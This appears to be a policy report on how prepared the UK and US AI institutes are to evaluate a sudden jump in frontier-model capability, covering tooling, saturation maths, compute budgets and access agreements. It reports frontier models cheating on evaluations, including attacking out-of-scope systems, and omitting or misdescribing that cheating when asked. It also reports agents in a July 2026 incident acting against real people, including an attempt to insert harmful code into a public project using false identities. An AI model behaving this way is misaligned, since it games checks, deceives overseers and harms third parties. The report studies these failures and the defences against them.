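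Security and health agencies lent specialists for the o1 tests. These specialists contributed knowledge that CAISI would struggle to find in new hires, but they did not take over running the tests. In an emergency, the NSA and CISA would probably need their specialists to defend networks. US law allows agencies to lend each other staff for longer periods, and CAISI can temporarily bring in people from universities and other outside bodies. IFP lists both as stopgaps and doubts that such measures would be enough even for its basic version of the center.

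Contractors could provide more skilled staff. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors in the government's classified testing scheme. These centres already have technical staff, secure buildings and contracts with the Defense Department, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. This is still only a proposal, and the federation intended it as an outside check on the NSA. It accepts that another assessor would add time and cost. The centres might also help when tests are needed quickly, if their staff had already practised on recent models.

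Governments could also hire during the emergency. In Britain, the Civil Service Commission lists short-term urgent need among the proper uses of an exception to open competition, so AISI could use an existing procedure. The US Commerce Department has a fund for one-off expenses, typically tens of millions of dollars a year, which IFP suggests could pay for surge capacity. A bill in Congress would extend NIST's power to hire critical technical experts until 2035 and set security rules for temporary fellows from outside government, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). But even with the money and legal powers, governments couldn't train a new tester within a week. New staff need security checks and accounts on the testing systems, and in the first weeks one of the 12 people who are already too busy would have to teach them how the tests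 work. Former testers could start faster, and an institute could ask departing testers whether they would return for a month in an emergency.

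## Can the tools still measure a much stronger model?

A former tester who came back to AISI for a month would probably recognise the software, but some of the tests might have become too easy since they left. In May 2026 AISI reported that two new models were passing almost all of the longest tasks in its main set of hacking tests. AISI could tell that they were better than earlier models, but not how much better. A much stronger model may also need far more computing time to show its full ability, and it may find ways to pass a test without doing the task.

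### What the testers use

AISI runs many of its evaluations with Inspect, its open-source testing software. Testers use Inspect to set out the tasks, connect a model to tools, score the results and log every step. They can then run the same test in the same way on models from different companies. AISI counts more than 240 contributors to the code, and a companion collection has over 200 ready-made evaluations.

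METR, a research non-profit that estimates how long a task AI agents can complete on their own, built its testing platform on Inspect. Apollo Research, another independent tester, gave up its own framework after a three-month trial because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. Other governments have also adopted Inspect. CAISI used its built-in agent program to test DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model. If British and American testers got different results during an emergency, using the same software would give them one less possible explanation to check.

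Agents that can run code could damage the systems around them, so testers put them in sandboxes, isolated environments such as virtual machines. The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its sandboxing tools in August 2025. In March 2026 it released SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox. It also used frontier models to look for security mistakes in its own research platform, and wrote about the results in early July.

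A testing team needs a lot of other infrastructure, and AISI says most teams build it from scratch. Its Engineering Playbook, published in June 2026, describes this infrastructure in five layers. "Evaluate" is the testing software, and "Isolate" covers how to match the sandbox to the danger of the work. "Connect" manages and records traffic between researchers and the companies' models. "Run" is the platform researchers work on. "Scale" provides enough computing power to run the largest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

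AISI has two main kinds of hacking test. Its "narrow" suite consists of several dozen self-contained tasks, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. Its cyber ranges are larger, and it had only two of them in May. Each simulates a small company network without active defences, and the model starts with a foothold inside it. The range called The Last Ones has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

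CAISI combines public tests with its own. For DeepSeek V4, it used its own PortBench; CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges; and SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software repair tasks. It ran the model on cloud computers and first reproduced the developer's score on a public test, to make sure that a setup mistake would not cause low scores on other tests.

To compare models across several tests, CAISI uses a method inspired by item response theory, a branch of statistics also used to design exams. The method estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A model that solves tasks that most others failed therefore gets a higher ability estimate than one that solves the same number of easy tasks. AISI and CAISI used this method in their joint test of Kimi K3. It works well with tests of different difficulty, but it can't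 rank two models that both solve everything.

### How long a test stays hard enough

A test is saturated when models score so high on it that it no longer tells them apart. Testers can roughly predict when this will happen from the length of task that models can complete and how fast that length is growing. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, uses a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that it completes 80% of the time. The task lengths are experts' measured times for more than a third of the tasks in the narrow suite and experts' estimates for the rest.

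Suppose the hardest task in a test takes a human C hours, models now have a time horizon of T hours, and T doubles every d months. After m months the time horizon will be T × 2^(m/d). The test saturates when this equals C, which happens after

m = d × log₂(C/T) months.

The logarithm counts how many doublings are left. If C is 20 hours, the length of The Last Ones, and T is, for illustration, 5 hours, two doublings are left (from 5 to 10 and from 10 to 20). The test then lasts another 16 months if the doubling time is 8 months, or 9.4 months if it is 4.7 months.

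AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026, using models released since late 2024 for the second estimate. In those three months, the expected life of the test in the example fell by more than six months, although the test had not changed. The newer estimate does not depend heavily on any one model, since it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out each model in turn. AISI calculated a similar figure, 4.2 months, from METR's results on software tasks.

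The estimate is less reliable for long tasks. Only six tasks in the narrow suite would take an expert eight hours or more, with the longest taking 12, and AISI had timed few people on them. If those six happen to suit AI models unusually well, the estimated time horizon of the best models is too high.

### Why a jump breaks the formula

The formula assumes steady growth. If a new model's time horizon is J times as long as the previous one's, the test's useful life immediately shortens by d × log₂(J) months. In the example, a jump from 5 hours to 20 uses up the whole 9.4 months. A model that reached 100 hours would get the same perfect score as one that reached 20. Testers could tell ministers that ability had grown at least fourfold, but not whether it had grown fourfold or twentyfold, which ministers would probably want to know.

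This is close to what happened with Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI gave it more computing time. AISI could therefore estimate the lower limit of the models' abilities much more confidently than the upper limit. It said it could not yet tell whether these results were a single break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

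The cyber ranges could still measure some further improvement, since the later version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed The Last Ones in only six of ten attempts. But they are of little help in placing a new model on a trend. AISI does not use them to calculate time horizons because two ranges are too few.

AISI plans to build new ranges, extend the existing ones and add active defences. By the formula, if the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a test will last a year only if its hardest task is about six times as long as the current horizon (2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9). If models can manage 14-hour tasks, the hardest task would need to take a human expert about 82 hours, or two full working weeks. Timing five experts on one such task would take ten weeks of skilled labour. Testers could use experts' estimates instead, but the baseline would be less certain.

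Human working time may eventually stop being a useful measure. In a research note, METR (2026) suggests that many benchmarks based on human abilities stop being useful as models become very good. Testers could then compare models with each other, or measure how much computation a model needs to finish a task, but a minister would find either measure harder to interpret than "a day's work for an expert".

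### How much computing a model needs

The 14-hour figure in that example comes from AISI's research on computing budgets. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and testers usually limit how many tokens it may use on each task. In its May estimates, AISI set the limit at 2.5 million. AISI knew that this limit understated what the models could do, but without it, success rates were too high to calculate time horizons.

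In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at AISI, studied what models can do beyond such limits. They gave six models up to 100 tasks from each of five public benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, with token limits 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. When a model's working memory filled up, the software replaced the earlier steps with a summary. The model could submit a new answer up to 999 times. Each model attempted each task ten times, and in five of those attempts the software told it whether its answers were right.

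They also used AISI's existing results on 71 narrow hacking tasks, where ten models had up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and on The Last Ones, where five models had up to 100 million. In those tests, the only feedback a model received from the software was whether it had completed the task.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, reports that models solved about 8% of the narrow hacking tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. None completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. On two sets of software tasks, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. On a set of medical questions, however, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI thinks that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program to see if it fails. Hacking tasks allow such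 checks, so low token limits are likely to mislead testers more about hacking than about medicine.

The token limit also affects the apparent speed of progress, because newer models made better use of extra tokens than older ones. For the best current models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Across the models released in the previous year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. These figures are averages, and on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test, newer models did worse than the ones they replaced.

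The table applies the saturation formula to these estimates and shows that the results depend heavily on the budget. It again assumes that the hardest task takes a human 20 hours.

| Time horizon (T) | Months left if T doubles every 8 months | Months left if T doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours (2.5 million tokens) | 26.6 | 15.6 |
| 5 hours (illustration) | 16.0 | 9.4 |
| 14 hours (50 million tokens) | 4.1 | 2.4 |

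Testers who looked only at results from the low limit would think they had more than a year to build a harder test, when they might have ten weeks. Even ten weeks may be optimistic, because AISI measured the 4.7-month doubling time at the low limit. If progress at the high limit is 60% faster over the whole period, T doubles about every 2.9 months and the test lasts six weeks. The 14-hour figure is also uncertain. It is probably an extrapolation, because it exceeds the 12 hours that AISI gave in May for the longest task in its narrow suite.

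Larger token budgets make testing slower and more expensive. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks would use at most 0.9 billion tokens with a limit of 2.5 million per attempt, and almost 18 billion with a limit of 50 million. In practice the difference would be smaller, since an attempt ends when the model succeeds. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) highlighted AISI's admission that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

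This makes it riskier to start with light tests, since a test that uses little computing time can miss the part of a jump that appears only when the model has a lot of it. Testers probably need both low-compute scores, which are comparable with the old baseline, and high-compute scores, which are closer to what a well-funded attacker could achieve. AISI now tests frontier models at several compute budgets. It is also trying to predict high-compute results from low-compute ones, which would be very useful in an emergency, but it still lists this as an open question.

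CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 a budget of 1 million "weighted" tokens per hacking task. CAISI counts these differently from the tokens in AISI's total, so the two limits aren't directly comparable. A government combining results from both institutes would need to account for this difference before drawing a trend line. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models over the same wide range of budgets.

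### When models cheat

Cheating distorts scores in the opposite direction. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as a model taking a shortcut to its goal by acting outside the task's scope or rules. For example, a model might look up the answer or attack a system that isn't part of the test. AISI does not assume that the model intends to deceive anyone.

To measure how often models cheated in its hacking tests, AISI had an AI monitor read the record of each run and mark whole runs and single actions as cheating or not. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cases of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. Because it misses some, the results are minimum figures.

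Every model tried to cheat in some runs, though nobody had asked it to. The Decoder gives the rates that AISI found:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI suspects that cheating depends more on how a company trains its models than on how capable they are. This is mildly encouraging, but a stronger model could cheat at the same rate and hide it much better.

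Most of these cheating attempts may not have affected a score. AISI also has people review the transcripts for all the capability results it publishes, and it believes that no cheating slipped through. CAISI measured how often cheating produced a "correct" solution. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe using an AI tool to search CAISI's old test records in late 2025. They found successful cheating in at least 0.3% of records from a public set of hacking challenges and at least 4.8% from an internal one. The higher rate came from a flaw in the task that led the scoring software to accept merely crashing the target as a solution. An error of almost five points could make an ordinary new model look like a modest advance, though it would hardly produce a large jump by itself.

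Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. When AISI asked, models often didn't mention that they had tried to cheat, and they described the attempt as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often omitted the attempt too. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

People therefore have to check, which takes time. If an institute ran 71 tasks five times each and a tenth of the 355 runs contained cheating, staff would have about 35 suspicious runs to examine, plus any false alarms. They would also need to read some of the other runs in case the monitor had missed cheating. AISI says this extra work delays its results and could in the worst case invalidate them. It cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as one that cheating seriously affected. It also worries that evaluators under time pressure may not be able to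 check properly.

Routine testing helps because testers can only improve a monitor by trying it on real examples of cheating, and every new model supplies some. The two institutes also share what they learn. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper with AISI and other testers on how to build such tools. CAISI also advised on the design of Inspect Scout, AISI's open-source software for analysing transcripts.

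### The July 2026 incident

On 21 July, in its article on cheating, AISI described a hacking test it had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model kept trying and used a service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage, and AISI strengthened its security. A week later, it discovered the worse incident that led it to pause its riskiest cyber tests.

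The test was routine. AISI ran seven models on a new cyber range and an existing one to compare the ranges. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time.

Agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs, and AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in those 10. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of them, out of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol for one, out of its 35. The other five models did nothing of the kind in 44 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it said that several cases had come close and that human vigilance had prevented harm.

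AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July. Within about an hour, staff had stopped all the runs, isolated the machines and cut off internal access to the most capable models. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, so some of it went unnoticed for up to three days. AISI had no system to monitor the test as it ran.

The agents did not break out of their sandbox, which AISI had tested for. They had no need to, because AISI had already given them internet access. AISI also blamed errors in some task instructions, which led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, although it also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct. Another cause it named was that testers had not told the agent to leave real people alone, because they had not thought this necessary. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk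 with earlier models, and it admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

AISI wanted tighter internet controls, live monitoring and redesigned tests in place before it resumed the paused work. The redesigned tests assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions. Several AISI teams worked on the repairs with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Most testing could resume around 1 October, about nine weeks after the alert, and AISI described the repairs made by then as a first phase. Later that month, AISI (2026) explained that the repairs were based on the principle that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

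### Did the incident help or harm readiness?

The incident is arguably a success for routine testing. AISI found the fault through its own procedures, when no minister was waiting for the results, and the repairs should make later tests safer. If AISI had first tested such a strong model during an emergency, it would have run into the same fault and might have had to stop partway through. It could also have caused damage just when the government most needed people to trust its testers.

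This is a better argument for testing strong models regularly than for testing in general. The 44 runs with the five other models did not reveal the problem, and years of safe tests had given AISI a reason to leave internet access open. A fault that only a strong model exposes will tend to appear when a much stronger model arrives, which is also when ministers want an answer within days. The misconfigured test described on 21 July had given some warning, but AISI had evidently not changed its standard settings enough by the 25th.

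The main evidence against AISI's readiness is its nine-week pause in the highest-risk cyber tests. The spring's jump had occurred in cyber, and another jump there would cause the most concern. At AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, the length of task that models can complete grows by more than a third in nine weeks. Anthropic also paused external cyber testing of its unreleased models for about a month after incidents of its own, and resumed by 1 September, according to The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026). For much of August, AISI would therefore have struggled to run a full cyber test on a new Anthropic model even if its own systems had been ready.

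However, AISI chose to pause, and some testing continued. On 28 September, just before it resumed most of its work, AISI published an evaluation of how often GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations. In a real emergency, ministers might have accepted more risk, or AISI might have run the hacking tests without internet access. Those results could have understated the model's abilities, but they would have been better than none. CAISI could perhaps have tested the model instead. These options are guesses, because none of these organisations has said that it had such a plan.

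The incident probably left AISI much less prepared in August and September, but better prepared for 2027 than it was in July. The length of the pause also suggests that another serious fault could stop the same tests again, despite the repairs. A separate second testing environment with simpler tools would let some work continue while staff repaired the main one. It would cost money, and staff would need to use it regularly to find its faults.

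Other governments have begun to plan for such accidents. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published in November 2026, advises organisations to practise emergency shutdowns and warns them not to rely only on instructions or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI showed in July that it could shut down a test within an hour of an alert, but it then took about nine weeks to restart most of the work. An institute preparing for a sudden jump should therefore practise restarting too.

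## What do the access agreements promise?

Developers share unreleased models with CAISI and AISI under access agreements, which are written understandings about what they will share, when and on what terms. From what is public, these agreements let testers get models but give them no right to demand one. Neither government appears to have published the terms that would matter most in an emergency, such as how much notice a developer must give before a release and how it can withdraw from the agreement.

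### The American agreements

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first two agreements on 29 August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each was a memorandum of understanding, which records what two parties intend to do and usually isn't legally binding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set up a framework for CAISI to receive "major new models" from each company before and after their public release. The parties would also do research together, and CAISI planned to work with AISI to suggest ways to make the companies' models safer. FedScoop noted that the agreements went further than the safety commitments 16 companies had already made, because they let the government review the models.

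It isn't clear what counts as "major". CAISI tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet less than two months later, so Anthropic was evidently willing to share an upgrade as well as a new model. The announcement also didn't say how long before release testers would get access. A developer could have kept to the announced wording by handing over a model the day before launch, though testers could do almost nothing useful in a day. The full memoranda may be stricter.

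The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. According to NIST, they cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research, and support testing in classified environments. CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements to fit the Commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that a spokesperson confirmed the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". Neither statement gave details of the changes.

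In 2024 the agreements' stated purpose was AI safety in general, while the 2026 announcement emphasised national security and competition with other countries. If a new model were much better than its predecessor at evading human control, but no better at hacking or weapons design, its developer might argue that the agreement didn't cover the problem. Only the parties know whether the text would support that argument.

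Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counted these five companies as all the major American frontier developers, which leaves out Meta. In June, a Meta spokesperson told reporters that the company hoped "to sign the agreement soon", according to Quartz (2026), but no announcement of a signing appears to have followed. The Next Web (2026) described Meta as conspicuously outside an arrangement its rivals had accepted. Meta's absence matters more than it once did because anyone could download its earlier Llama models, but testers need the company's help to examine a closed model such as Muse Spark, which it released in April.

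No Chinese developer is known to have an agreement with either institute. Both institutes can still test Chinese open-weight models after release. NIST notes that CAISI has assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June. But attackers can download such a model on the same day as the testers.

### AISI's arrangements

AISI uses different words for its arrangements with different companies. In a September 2025 entry on its list of posts, it called its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "ongoing voluntary collaborations". In December 2025 it announced "a new research MOU" with Google DeepMind. A collaboration with Microsoft followed on 5 May 2026, the day CAISI announced its own agreement with the company. AISI's collaboration covers tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards, as well as research on how society can withstand AI's effects. The list includes no similar arrangement with Meta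 or xAI.

These labels may or may not reflect differences in access. A research memorandum could cover joint papers but not a test of Google's next model, or it could cover both. The dates also don't reliably show when access began. Anthropic gave AISI the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before the model's launch in June 2024, according to MeriTalk. The post on voluntary collaborations came 15 months later.

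AISI's April 2024 agreement with CAISI also provides for exchanging staff and sharing access to models. In principle this gave Britain a second way to see an American model, though a developer would presumably have to consent before CAISI shared its unreleased model with another government. Access also depends on the US government, whose officials asked developers in September 2026 to keep new models from British testers.

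The table sets out the publicly known terms, including those of the separate federal scheme that President Trump ordered in June 2026.

| Term | CAISI's agreements | AISI's arrangements | The June 2026 order and its framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | "Major new models" in 2024; current definition unpublished | Unpublished | Closed models above a classified threshold for hacking ability |
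| Notice before release | Access before release, but no published number of days | Unpublished | Up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get the model |
| Reduced safeguards | Common in practice; unclear whether promised | Given for some tests; unclear whether promised | Unpublished |
| Classified testing | Supported | Unpublished | The benchmark is classified |
| Confidentiality | Unpublished | Unpublished | Required, but detailed terms unpublished |
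| Publication of results | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Duration and exit | Unpublished | Unpublished | Voluntary; no public end date |

The agreements may contain unpublished terms, and the companies' lawyers have probably insisted on several. But outsiders can't tell whether a developer that stops sharing has broken a promise or used an exit that the agreement allows. Parliament and Congress would struggle to hold anyone to account for the loss of access, because they wouldn't know what the company had promised.

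Whether CAISI can publish its findings can depend on a rule that outsiders haven't seen. In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies put the new order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. AISI nevertheless published its joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, so the pause may apply mainly to American models, which the agreements cover. A clause giving CAISI the right to publish would have stopped companies from blocking its reports, but it probably wouldn't have prevented this pause, because the government ordered it.

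### Executive Order 14409

The 30-day access request comes from Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order told several departments to create the classified hacking tests and a voluntary framework for access to models. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model", according to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The developer can also help choose the trusted partners, who are supposed to use their early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

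Thirty days is a maximum, so offering five days would also fit the order's wording. Someone also has to test a model to find out whether it passes the threshold, which can use up part of the access period. If a developer finishes a model 30 days before it plans to give it to trusted partners, and officials need ten days to decide that the order covers it, they have 20 days left for everything else unless the developer delays the launch.

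An earlier draft of the order, which Trump declined to sign in May, would have allowed the government access to a model up to 90 days before its wider release, Gizmodo reported. The cut to 30 days in the signed order is probably smaller than it looks, because the 30 days are counted back from the day trusted partners get the model. If partners got it 60 days before the public, the government could first see it 90 days before public release under either version.

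The order has little legal force over developers. It rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing or clearance for new models. It also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. A company whose secrets leaked from a government test could not sue under the order alone, and would need a contract or some other law. The confidentiality terms therefore matter a great deal to developers.

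The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model. A major developer could decline to take part, officials could define covered models too narrowly, or the review could be too short. Under the order, agencies also have to pay for the tests' staff and computing time from their existing budgets.

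The NSA has the central role in testing, though its director must consult the president's science adviser and the heads of two cybersecurity offices, among others, before deciding that a model is covered. The leading agencies must also consult several bodies, including NIST, CAISI's parent. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no technically qualified outsider to catch mistakes. The agencies running the classified tests may also not make full use of CAISI's experience, which could leave the government less ready for a sudden jump in capability. CAISI's agreements allow classified testing and let staff from other agencies take part, so the government could combine the two efforts.

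If a new model made a sudden advance in biology, the 30-day request wouldn't apply unless the model also passed the hacking threshold. Officials would have to rely on CAISI's agreements instead.

### The August framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went over the framework the day after the announcement with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms.

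Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from people briefed on those meetings. They said it applies to closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). During the review, models would stay in high-security environments with limits on staff access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several offices would take part. They encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to public release, which makes the results more relevant to the final product but leaves less time to act on them.

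The framework leaves out open-weight models. This is odd, because a company can withdraw a closed model if someone discovers a danger after launch, but it can't recall an open one that thousands of people have downloaded. The omission probably matters less for now, because open models still trail closed ones. AISI estimated this summer that two leading Chinese open models had the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Testing the best closed models therefore gives some warning of what open ones will soon be able to do. But the lag was six to ten months for most of 2025, so the warning time is getting shorter.

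In September, CBS News described the framework as hidden, and by early December the White House still appeared not to have released it. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that unclassified status didn't mean officials would "broadcast them to everyone".

Keeping the test tasks secret makes sense because a developer could train a model on leaked ones. It is harder to see why officials should hide how much notice they want or whom a developer should contact. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. A Cato Institute (2026) article complained that the public would not learn the criteria or the reasons for any decision. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a coalition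 from the left and right was calling for publication.

Critics have mostly worried about fairness. Nolan (2026) reports their concern that Washington may be quietly giving the companies it briefed a head start. The secrecy could also delay an emergency test. Semafor pointed out that companies officials didn't brief may face a complicated choice about whether to take part. If one of them unexpectedly built a much stronger model, its staff might spend the first few days finding out which office to contact. America's allies are in a similar position, since it was unclear when the framework was finished whether foreign governments could be trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

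### A right, a procedure and a habit

An access agreement can provide a legal right, a working procedure or a habit of cooperation. Suppose a developer tells CAISI that its new model is much better at hacking than any before it, but that it won't share the model until next month. If CAISI had a legal right to the model, it could ask a court to order the company to hand it over. If they had a working procedure, they could move the model into a secure facility within hours, but only once the company consented. If the company were in the habit of cooperating, it probably wouldn't have refused to share the model now.

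Nothing public suggests that either institute has a legal right of access to a model. NIST describes CAISI's agreements as voluntary, AISI uses the same word for its work with Anthropic and OpenAI, and the executive order states that it does not create a mandatory scheme. More testing can't create such a right, which would have to come from legislation or a binding contract.

The US government has other ways to pressure a developer. Forlini reports that in June it effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company to improve their security before they became available again. A developer thinking of refusing CAISI would surely remember this. But the pressure came from export law, which would exist even if CAISI had never tested a model. AISI has no comparable power over American companies.

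The working procedure benefits most from routine testing. Testers may have a written agreement to receive a model with reduced safeguards, but they have to test it to discover that its tools don't work properly, as happened with o1. The next time, they can ask for a working version in advance. Practice can also shape the rules. Semafor reported that people expected the August framework to mirror evaluations that were already under way. If it did, officials could write it in 60 days partly because CAISI and the companies had already worked out how to run such tests.

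Cooperation has outlasted some of the policy behind it. NIST's 2024 announcement linked the first agreements to President Biden's executive order on AI. Trump rescinded that order on his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service notes, but CAISI continued testing. Anthropic's agreement was still in force in May 2026, shortly after the White House removed a former Anthropic researcher as CAISI's director.

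It is hard to say how much of this came from routine testing. Regular contact gives each side reason to trust the other with sensitive information. But the companies may also have kept sharing because they wanted government contracts, hoped to avoid stricter laws or found the results useful. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in 2024 that the company's work with CAISI drew on the institute's "wide expertise" to test its models rigorously before wide release. A company that shares because the results are useful will probably continue while the tests remain useful and place little burden on it. In an emergency, the same test could delay a launch or lead to export controls, so past cooperation is a much weaker guide to what the company would do then.

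### Are voluntary terms good enough?

Voluntary agreements are quick to make and change. CAISI renegotiated its older agreements without waiting for Congress, where proposals to require testing before release had not become law. If hacking tests suddenly needed different access, officials and a willing company could agree on it in an afternoon, while a detailed statute might take years to amend.

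The agreements can also give testers deeper access than a legal minimum would. A company ordered to provide "the model" might provide only that, while a willing one can also lend the engineers who know the model best, switch off its filters and say where the company's own tests went wrong. Companies find it easier to be candid when the testers can't fine them or block their products, and when they trust the testers to keep secrets. However, the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. A serious theft would give every developer a reason to share less.

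These advantages would be smaller if a law set only a minimum, such as access to every frontier model two weeks before release, and left companies free to offer more. Some companies might then become less open because they would treat the testers as regulators. But testers would still be entitled to the minimum if relations broke down, while the present agreements may not guarantee them any access.

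The main objection to voluntary terms is that no public term prevents a developer from leaving when it likes. If one left, the government would lose access to that company's models just when it might need to test one. Officials would still have their staff, software and earlier test scores, but they would have to judge the new model from the company's own results until its release.

Testers also depend on the companies they test. The developer largely decides which version they see and how long they have it. The three leading developers commented on a draft of the framework for reviewing their own models, which was sensible because a scheme that no company would join is useless. But an institute that needs a developer's permission to test its next model has a reason to be lenient with the current one. There is no public evidence that CAISI or AISI has been lenient, though outsiders would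 find it hard to tell because the terms on publication are secret.

Voluntary terms probably work better than compulsory ones would for a typical new model, because the company has little to lose and testers benefit from its help. They are much less suited to a capability jump, when the company may have far more to lose. A clause requiring notice before a company leaves could reduce this weakness without any new law. If a developer releases a major model every four months and has to give six months' notice, testers will see at least one more model after it announces its departure. The company could still break a promise made in a non-binding memorandum, but it would have to do so openly if the clause were public.

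## What happened when a sharp jump came in April 2026?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking to offer to the public. This is the closest thing so far to a real test of evaluation readiness, and Britain did fairly well. AISI had already tested the model under its voluntary arrangement with Anthropic. AISI published its results six days after the announcement, and ministers cited them to businesses two days later. The US Treasury warned banks on the day of the announcement, but CAISI appears not to have published any findings about the model.

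A real emergency could be harder to handle. Anthropic itself warned of the danger and withheld the model from the public, so testers weren't rushing to finish before a launch or dealing with a company that wanted to downplay the danger.

### Who knew what, and when

- 24 February: Anthropic let its staff start using an early version, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).
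- Before 7 April: Outside testers examined the model. They included government organisations, which Anthropic didn't name.
- 7 April: Anthropic announced the model and gave it only to selected organisations, for defensive work, in a programme it named Project Glasswing. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street leaders to an urgent meeting about it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).
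- Later that week: Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, revealed that AISI had tested the model and found it the most capable it had ever evaluated for cyber, according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*.
- 13 April: AISI published its evaluation, which MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds* (2026) covered that evening.
- 14 April: Politico reported that CAISI was testing the model's hacking ability. Reuters could not immediately confirm this, according to Reuters' *Federal agencies skirt Trump’s Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026).
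- 15 April: Two British ministers published an open letter warning businesses about AI-driven cyberattacks.
- 21 April: Axios reported that CISA, the US cyber defence agency, still had no access, although the NSA was using the model.
- 22 April: Britain's security minister announced £90 million for cyber resilience.
- 13 May: AISI published results for a newer and stronger version of the model.
- Mid-June: The US government used export controls to take two successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market.

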